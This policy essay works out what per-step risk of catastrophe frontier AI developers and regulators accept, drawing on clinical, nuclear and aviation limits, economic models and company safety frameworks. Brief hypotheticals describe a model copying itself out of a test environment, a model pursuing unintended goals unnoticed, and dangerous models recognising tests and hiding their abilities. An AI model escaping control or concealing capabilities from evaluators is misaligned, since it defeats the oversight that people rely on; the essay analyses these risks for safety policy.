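Suppose three developers each take 20 steps, each step carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe caused by any developer ends the series for all. The cumulative risk over the 60 steps is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 percent, although each developer's own 20 steps carry a risk of only 18 percent. To hold the total to 1 percent, each step could carry a risk of about 0.017 percent, or one in 6,000. If each developer instead limited its own risk to 1 percent, the total would be 3 percent, and a fourth developer would raise it again unless the others lowered their limits.

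In the AI Futures Project's example, a total risk of 40 percent across three companies over 18 months works out to roughly 1 percent per company per month, which can sound modest.

Adding the three separate risks of 18 percent gives 55 percent, which is too high because it counts cases in which more than one developer would have caused the catastrophe more than once. The proper way to divide the blame is to assign each catastrophe to the developer who would cause it first. Three identical developers then have shares of 15 percent each, which add up to 45 percent. The shares can also be unequal. In one variant of a model of two rival countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a 10.3 percent probability of catastrophe even if both keep to a 36-month pause, and 8.9 percentage points of that come from the country that is behind, whose safety research is slower.

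Multiplying over 60 steps assumes that the developers' risks are independent, but common causes matter here as well. If all three developers rely on the safety method that has a 10 percent chance of a flaw, the cumulative risk is 10 percent, barely more than the 8.8 percent for one developer alone. If the unknown threshold lies at the same capability for everyone, three developers that each advance 5 units run the same 50 percent risk as one, because only the furthest advance counts. If each developer has its own threshold because it builds its models differently, the combined risk is 87.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh make the danger depend only on the leading developer. In his main scenario, Gan counts every developer but scales their hazards so that, when all move at the same pace, the total doesn't depend on how many there are.

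Competition also affects how fast developers advance. In Gan's model, each of three equal companies considers only a third of the hazard it adds, because the rest falls on its rivals, but it keeps the whole advantage of arriving earlier. If one company nearly stops its capability research, the others slow down only partly, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a rule makes all three slow down to the same extent, the probability falls to 6 percent, but the same capability gain takes 69 months instead of 18. If the delay is limited to a year, the best rule that treats all three alike still leaves a 47 percent risk.

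## What could justify an accepted risk per step in AI scaling

A regulator can calculate a limit for each step from an acceptable cumulative risk, but choosing that cumulative risk is harder. Doctors who accept severe side effects in a quarter of their trial patients can defend that rate on the grounds that the patients are gravely ill, agreed to take part and may benefit, that most of the harm is reversible, and that an ethics committee approved the plan. A developer who proposes a per-step risk of catastrophe has to show that the same facts hold or give other reasons.

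### Do the clinical premises hold?

Patients in a phase I trial consent individually and can decline if they find the risk too high, but nobody can opt out of an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its developer no longer controls. Governments do impose some risks without asking each person, such as when they license a nuclear power station, so the lack of individual consent doesn't rule out every risk. But the risks they accept are far lower than those in phase I trials. Treatment kills about 0.5 percent of patients in first-in-human cancer trials. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the UK's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The higher figure is a fiftieth of the death rate in the trials, although one is measured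 per plant-year and the other per course of treatment.

In a trial, the person at risk is also the person who may get better. This is partly true of AI scaling. AI could eventually benefit nearly everyone, for example through new medicines, but the money goes first to developers and their investors, and some of the people exposed to the risk will die before any benefit reaches them. The premise is not very strong in phase I trials either, because only about one patient in five responds to the drug.

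Few people exposed to AI risk are gravely ill in the ordinary sense, but Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that we all are in a wider sense. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. AI far more capable than humans might bring about that improvement. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. The comparison fits the old and the sick best, since a healthy child has much more to lose and can wait for a better surgeon. The stakes also differ, because a failed operation kills one patient, while AI of this kind could kill everyone.

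Institutions could provide outside review. In a drug trial, the ethics committee doesn't profit from the drug and can refuse to approve the trial. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits for AI, because the harm falls mostly on outsiders and companies have worse incentives. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, that would require both the developer and an independent body to approve the most dangerous scientific models. Such review would make the decision more legitimate, but the reviewers would still need a figure for the acceptable risk per step.

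### Recoverable incidents and irreversible catastrophe

Some AI failures are as limited and reversible as most DLTs. A new model might write faulty code that takes a service down for a day, or help a fraudster steal money that a bank later refunds. The developer can withdraw the model, pay compensation and fix the fault. If failures were of this kind, it might be tolerable for a developer to have to withdraw perhaps one release in ten. A company could weigh the cost of the incidents against the value of the releases, as it would for other products. People also learn from such incidents. As Founding Fuel notes, aviation became safer because investigators studied crashes, a method that doesn't work if people can't recover from the first failure.

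Many possible harms lie between a refunded fraud and the end of civilisation. An attack that kills a thousand people is irreversible for them, but society survives it and can change its rules. Some regulators deal with this range by lowering the accepted probability faster than the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths. The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so it is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. The same formula would set a limit of about 1 in 6 × 10²² a year for the deaths of all 8 billion people. Nobody could show that any activity met that limit, so regulators can't simply extend a rule written for power stations to human extinction.

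A limit that allows some recoverable incidents also allows some risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model copies itself out of a test environment and the developer finds the copy within an hour, before it does any harm. Another time, the developer might be too late. If 5 percent of steps lead to such an escape and one escape in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, the per-step risk of catastrophe from escapes alone is 1 in 20,000. A developer therefore shouldn't class an incident as recoverable only because it was contained that time.

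### Borrowing a limit from aviation or nuclear power

The simplest way to set an acceptable probability of catastrophe is to copy the limit from an industry that already has one. According to Koessler and colleagues, the probability in American aviation of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. To apply this limit to AI, someone has to decide what corresponds to an hour of flight.

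If a developer releases a model every six months, each step lasts 4,380 hours. If an hour of running the model counts as one flight-hour, a limit of one catastrophe per billion flight-hours allows a risk of about 1 in 230,000 per step. But developers run many copies at once. If a million copies ran all the time and each counted as an aircraft, the same limit would allow an average of more than four catastrophes per step. A plane crash also kills at most a few hundred people. Matching the expected deaths per hour, with 300 people on the aircraft and 8 billion on Earth, would lower the limit to about 1 in 6 trillion per step, even if each hour counted only once regardless of the number of copies.

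The nuclear limits are easier to convert because they apply to a person's risk of death. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. The limits are annual, so the limit for a six-month step is half as large.

| Borrowed limit | What is held equal | Limit for a six-month step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Risk per hour of operation | 1 in 230,000 |
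| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Expected deaths per hour | 1 in 6 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Each person's risk of death | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in a million per plant-year | Each person's risk of death | 1 in 2 million |

If three developers are scaling up and each counts as a plant, everyone faces three times the risk in the last two rows. Under the usual two-limit system, a nuclear operator whose risk meets the looser limit but not the stricter one must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

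Copied limits may have no better foundation than the target toxicity rates in cancer trials. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have taken their limits from other industries or countries. These limits can still differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, accepted probabilities range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, so a developer who may choose which industry to copy can choose how strict its limit is. A limit on each person's risk also doesn't distinguish between an event that kills one person among millions and one that kills everyone.

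Even so, the borrowed figures make some proposals hard to defend. A developer who asks for a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per six-month step is asking for 200 times the risk that the UK regulator calls unacceptable for people who live near a reactor. The developer could answer that AI will bring far greater benefits than another power station. Koessler and colleagues also doubt that any other industry offers comparable benefits, and suggest that regulators may have to weigh the benefits of AI against its harms directly.

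### Weighing benefit against loss

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), works out how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. For each year that the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent and humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones says that he made the risk figure up. Another year is worthwhile as long as

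risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth in consumption

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. At the start, running the AI for a year brings an expected loss of 1 percent × 6 = 6 percent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 percent. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and their remaining years are worth more dollars, so the ratio of 6 rises. The society should stop when it reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

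How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With γ = 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a cumulative risk of 33 percent for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4 percent, and with γ = 3, after less than two and a half years, at a risk of 2 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the cost at the start is 12 percent, and the society should never switch the AI on.

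The same inequality limits the risk of a single step. For the average American, a step that permanently raised everyone's consumption by 1 percent would justify an extinction risk of at most a sixth of 1 percent, or 0.17 percent. With γ = 2, somebody who consumes half as much should accept up to 0.4 percent for the same step, and somebody who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.08 percent. Jones makes the general point that poor people have more reason to take such gambles. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same effect over time, in models where a society gives up some growth for safety as it grows richer.

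In a second version, Jones compares a world with AI to one without it, where consumption still grows by 2 percent a year. The AI poses a one-time risk of extinction when it is introduced. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

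With γ at 2 or 3, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk. If AI halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a risk above 25 percent would be worth taking even for someone who cares little about extra wealth.

Bostrom's argument depends almost entirely on how much superintelligence would lengthen lives. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

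The people covered by these averages have conflicting interests. If success adds 20 years for everyone, a person with 10 years left gains from any risk below 67 percent, but a person with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25 percent. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an even earlier launch, presumably because the old and the ill have the least time to wait. That may be fair among patients, but it gives the young person no way to decline the risk.

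*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also explicitly limits its calculation to people who already exist, and Bostrom says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Counting future people doesn't automatically make the accepted risk small. Jones gives an example in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50 percent risk of extinction, even with future generations counted in full. But the example assumes that the number of births stays the same, so the population doubles. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births. The total years lived would not change, so by that measure longer lives alone would justify no risk.

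A developer deciding on one step can usually wait, so the decision should compare launching now with launching later, rather than with never launching. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people, or 0.8 percent of those alive, would die during a year's delay and lose their chance of a much longer life. Even someone who cares only about existing people should therefore wait a year if the delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For example, a 5 percent risk isn't worth taking if another year of safety work would reduce it to 4 percent. In Bostrom's own timing model, where safety improves during the wait, the best delay is mostly less than ten years, and zero where the initial risk is low. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, reported that pausing is best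 in some cases.

Results that range from 2 to 97 percent give a regulator little guidance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) criticizes models of this type for using one number, γ, both to describe an individual's preference between having more now and having more later and to decide how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Nobody has shown that one attitude determines the other. Jones acknowledges that his model also simplifies by counting a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people think the first is worse.

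The calculations are still useful because they show what a developer must believe to justify a given risk. Anyone who defends a total risk of 20 or 30 percent must think either that the benefit of extra wealth declines unusually slowly as people get richer or that AI will greatly lengthen lives. They must also think that waiting a few years could not make these gains safer to achieve.

### Asking the people exposed

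A regulator could skip the calculation and find out what risk people would accept. Beth Barnes runs METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, she said she would expect the world to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner isn't worth a "whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation. This is her expectation, not a survey result. People could also hold that view and still accept a higher risk if the alternative were never getting the benefits. She seems to mean the total risk across all steps. Twenty steps at 0.9 percent each would carry a cumulative risk of 17 percent, even though each step is below 1 percent.

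A survey could test her claim, but the answers would depend heavily on the question. Respondents would need to know which event the risk refers to, over what period, what they would gain, and what would happen otherwise. For example, a 1 percent risk every year sounds like a 1 percent risk in total but comes to nearly 10 percent over ten years. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* quotes the International AI Safety Report, which 100 experts helped to write, as finding that experts disagree about whether human extinction from AI is plausible. Respondents who think it impossible might say they would tolerate a 5 percent risk only because they don't believe the risk exists, so their answers wouldn't show whether they would accept a real one.

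Economists avoid some of these problems by looking at what people do, for example how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The $10 million that Jones uses as the value of an American life corresponds to about $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. At that rate, a 1 percent risk would come to $100,000, or two and a half years of an average American's consumption. That is probably too low, because people tend to want disproportionately more for large risks, and the figure covers only their own deaths, not their children's.

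Suppose a good survey found that the median person would accept a total risk of 0.1 percent. A regulator who adopted that figure would expose half the population to more risk than they had agreed to. In a clinical trial, those people would decline to enroll. Defenders can reply that democracies settle other public risks this way, and that a majority's considered view is a better basis for the limit than a developer's private judgement. But the objection has no complete answer, because future generations and people in other countries have no vote.

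A risk limit of zero, taken literally, would forbid nearly everything, including keeping the models that already exist and building no new ones. Some people would nonetheless accept no risk at all, and the Strategic Foresight Group, as Founding Fuel reports, asks whether anyone should tolerate any risk to the survival of civilisation. Physicists faced this question before the first atomic test in 1945, when they considered whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. They went ahead because they had concluded that the risk was vanishingly small, which still required them to judge how small a risk was acceptable.

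### Comparing with not proceeding

Developers often defend a step by arguing that the danger exists anyway, so what counts is the marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to some baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out how to estimate it. Analysts first use past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the risk of, say, a cyberattack carried out without language models, and then estimate how much the models add. Counting only marginal risk is sensible where the dangerous ability is already common. For models that anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal if a new model only replicates what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

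Looking at marginal risk works less well for the catastrophes that matter most here. Without AI, there is no risk of losing control of an AI, so all of that risk is marginal. For other risks, Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated in absolute terms, since 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. They also note that nobody has settled what the baseline should be. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models.

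The choice matters because some of these baselines move. Suppose the probability of a devastating cyberattack is 1 percent a year, and a rule lets each new model add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the models already in use. If 30 models each add the full amount, the probability rises to 4 percent a year, although every release complied with the rule. If the rule instead lets each model raise the risk by a tenth of its current level, the probability can reach 17 percent after 30 models. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heating water. If the baseline were fixed at the original 1 percent, with a total allowance of half a percentage point, the sixth model to add 0.1 points would break the rule.

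Companies can also use their competitors' releases to excuse their own. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. Releasing either one would raise the probability of an attack from 1 to 3 percent a year, and releasing both would raise it to 3.2 percent. Each company assumes that the other will release its model, so each reports that its own adds only 0.2 percentage points. Both release, and the probability rises by 2.2 points. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows a comparison with competitors to justify a release.

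If a careful developer stops and a careless rival takes the lead, the total risk may rise. But going ahead lowers the total only if it reduces the rival's risk by more than the risk it adds. Suppose the careful developer's step carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and a rival will take its own step regardless, at a risk of 2 percent. The total risk is 2 percent if the careful developer stays out and just under 3 percent if both go ahead. To lower the total by taking part, the careful developer would have to cut the rival's risk below about 1 percent, for example by sharing safety methods or persuading governments to impose rules. So a developer who cites rivals to justify a step should have to show how that step changes what they do.

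European transport regulators compare new systems with old ones too, and require that a new system bring no more risk than the best existing one. This rule is less dangerous for transport than it would be for AI, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model may be used alongside earlier models and may increase what people can do with them. Comparing a release with the status quo can therefore help a regulator judge how much the release matters, but the comparison needs a fixed baseline and a limit on total risk.

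### From a total to a figure per step

The accepted risk per step depends heavily on the total risk chosen. Suppose a regulator applies the UK's upper nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe. Over ten years, the risk budget is 0.1 percent. The regulator reserves half of it for the state hazard, the danger from models already in use, and leaves 0.05 percent for new steps. Three developers each take two steps a year, for a total of 60 steps. Dividing the 0.05 percent equally allows each step a risk of about 0.0008 percent, or 1 in 120,000.

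The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Limit per step |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 120,000 |
| Four steps a year for each developer | 1 in 240,000 |
| Only the leading developer's steps add risk | 1 in 40,000 |
| 90% of the budget reserved for state hazard | 1 in 600,000 |
| Total of 0.001%, from the lower nuclear limit | 1 in 12 million |
| Total of 1%, the smallest risk Barnes expects people to reject | 1 in 12,000 |
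| Total of 4.9%, from Jones with γ = 2 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Total of 29%, from Jones with γ = 2 and half the mortality | 1 in 410 |

The assumptions about steps and developers change the limit by a factor of 15 between the strictest and loosest rows, while the choice of total accepted risk changes it by a factor of about 29,000. Most of that larger gap comes from a disagreement about what kind of decision this is, which better forecasts of AI progress would not settle. The nuclear limits suit a risk that an industry imposes on the public, while Jones's 29 percent suits a gamble that people take for much longer lives.

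The regulator also has to decide which catastrophes count toward the risk budget. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes separate limits for the risk that each component of an AI system contributes. Dividing the 1 in 120,000 equally among biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would give each a limit of 1 in 360,000. The total accepted risk stays the same as long as the separate limits add up to it. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, or 90 in a million in total. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, which is about the same.

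A developer can't measure a risk of 1 in 120,000 directly, so it has to translate the limit into something testable, such as the chance that the next model crosses a capability threshold. If one crossing in 500 led to catastrophe, the developer could accept a 1 in 240 chance of crossing. If one in 50 did, the acceptable chance would be 1 in 2,400. Past incidents provide little data for estimating how often a crossing would lead to catastrophe, so Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform, but not determine, where developers set their capability thresholds.

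## The risk that present AI safety rules accept

AI companies have set capability thresholds without first deciding how much risk they will accept. A company's safety policy typically describes a dangerous ability, lists protections for models that have it, and calls for the remaining risk to be "acceptable" or "low". American lawmakers define the size of a catastrophe in dollars and casualties, but not how likely one must be before the government steps in. Anyone who follows such a rule still accepts some probability of disaster. For a simple rule, one can estimate the accepted risk, as statisticians did for the 3+3 rule in cancer trials.

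### What the companies promise

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to promise to keep risk under a ceiling. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it had also committed from the start to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

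Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that the danger depends on every developer, so the world could become less safe if a careful company stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections. Its stated aim is now for its models to do the world more good than harm.

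The policy has four capability thresholds, parts of which are quite exact. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with, for example, millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic also treats that threshold as met if AI starts improving twice as fast, plausibly because of automation.

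The policy is much vaguer about how much risk may remain. For known kinds of weapon, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that the model won't make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 0.1 percent a year without the model. One reader may consider a rise to 0.11 percent significant, while another may not object until the chance reaches 0.2 percent. Both could claim to follow the policy, though the second accepts ten times as much added risk.

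Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It also warns that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and would eventually like outside bodies to judge the arguments. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway.

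Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said these reports would "quantify risk", but the headline claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend, which nobody has noticed and which affects its behaviour everywhere. If this happened, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe.

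The risk those phrases allow depends on the probabilities they stand for. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, there is a 2 percent chance that the model is misaligned in this way and the protections don't hold. With 1 percent and 80 percent, the chance is 0.2 percent. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, four such arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they rest on different evidence, but much less so if they share a weakness. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the risk report's method but agreed that the risk is low.

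OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. Under its rules, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model at the Critical level, it must meet the same standard during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

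The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a numerical risk level. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each major risk, leave a safety margin, and explain why they regard the remaining risk as acceptable. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk. A company could therefore satisfy the code without stating a probability, and it chooses its own acceptable level of risk.

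*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, which the researchers think companies should express as a probability and severity of harm. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

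These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and measure what companies have put in writing, which may differ from what they do. But the weakness is widespread across companies. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 75 percent in risk governance but only 39 percent in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance, because there is so little good practice to copy.

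### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

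After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, that the model did meet the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

OpenAI released the model with limited access to its strongest cyber abilities, trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also hinder some agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

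OpenAI therefore treated Critical as a level that calls for more protection, as its framework allows, and went ahead. Oncologists do something similar when they give a patient more chemotherapy than usual together with a drug that restores white blood cells. They can tell from blood counts within weeks whether that drug is working. A developer whose safeguards against a rare catastrophe are too weak may not find out until it happens.

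Once a model has certainly crossed the threshold, the risk depends on how often the safeguards fail and what happens when they do. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. How reliable safeguards must be to do that depends on how many people try to get round them. Suppose skilled attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 63 percent. The safeguards would have to stop 99.999 percent to reduce that chance to 1 percent, yet a company could truthfully describe either system as blocking nearly every attack.

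*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company paused internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. These changes are probably improvements, but nobody could have predicted from the words "sufficiently minimized" that OpenAI would release one Astra model at its highest danger level and hold back the next.

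*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. A company that acts on such a forecast is responding to the overshoot probability, as a doctor does when declining to raise a dose that might turn out too toxic.

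Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay and said no safety incident had prompted it. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur) reports that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying training postpones a new capability altogether, but a company that delays only the release may already be using the model internally. Anyone setting a limit on the risk per step therefore has to specify whether the step is training or release.

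OpenAI's leaders have also proposed a way to measure steps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and want companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A reliable scale would stop developers from evading a per-step limit by taking many tiny steps, but regulators would still have to decide how much risk to allow per step.

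### What a government could block

Anthropic has also been pitching draft legislation to American lawmakers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, the government could block a frontier model under the draft only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to cost over $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and it would have to result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

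CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all current US bills define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. The American figures set only a minimum severity, so an attack that injures 51 people falls in the same category as one that kills millions.

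The draft's minimum severity can give odd results when nobody has set a probability. The government couldn't block a model certain to cause $900 million in damage, but it might be able to block one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion, an expected damage of only $2 million.

Whether the government could block the second model depends on what "foreseeable" means. Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, and people can anticipate very unlikely events. If a judge took the word to mean "more likely than not", the government would have to allow a model with a 49 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a chance of 1 in 1,000 were enough, the government could block a model 490 times less likely to cause one.

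"Imminent" also requires the danger to be close in time. A developer might be about to train a model with a substantial chance of crossing a dangerous threshold, yet any attack could be a year away. Danger from a deployed model can also add up over months without seeming imminent in any one of them.

Such a demanding test has some justification, because blocking a product is a drastic use of government power. In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", in line with a Californian law, SB 53. That wording helps determine which risks a developer has to manage and report, and a stricter standard makes sense before a government may forbid a model. But "imminent" makes the government wait until the danger is close, although it would be most useful to act earlier. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, thinks the bill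 would set an enormously high bar. Thezvi doubts that the bill would be better than none, given how much state law it would override.

Mathur reports that Amodei's more recent proposals would let regulators stop a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if they judged the risk "unacceptable". Regulators could act much earlier than under the draft bill, but the proposals leave them to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

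In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan centres on a date, but the date doesn't determine the total risk, because how much the delay reduces risk depends on what researchers and companies do with the ten extra years.

Delay needn't sacrifice most of the economic benefit. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes a footnote from the plan, in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s despite severe limits on AI progress. If anything like that is possible, wealth alone is a weak reason to accept a larger risk to go faster.

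### The probability inside a test rule

Suppose a company's rule is to test each new model for a dangerous ability and proceed only if it finds nothing. This rule implies a tolerance for risk even though it contains no probability, and anyone can calculate that tolerance from three assumptions. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the next model is dangerous, the company runs three tests, and each test catches a dangerous model 70 percent of the time.

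If the tests err independently, all three miss a dangerous model with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. The chance that the company proceeds with a dangerous model is then

0.10 × 0.027 = 0.27 percent

If the tests always err together, they are no better than one test, and the chance is

0.10 × 0.30 = 3 percent

A policy that requires three tests is compatible with both figures, and the truth probably lies between them. Some dangerous models might evade every test, for instance by recognising that they are being tested and hiding what they can do. For the others, each test's chance of catching a model might be independent of the other tests' results. The table varies the share of dangerous models that evade every test and keeps the share that each test catches at 70 percent of all dangerous models.

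| Dangerous models that defeat every test | Chance of proceeding with a dangerous model, 3 tests | Same chance, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

If even a tenth of dangerous models can pass every test, the risk is four times as high as it would be if the tests' errors were independent, and seven more tests hardly reduce it. The company would do better to look for a different kind of evidence.

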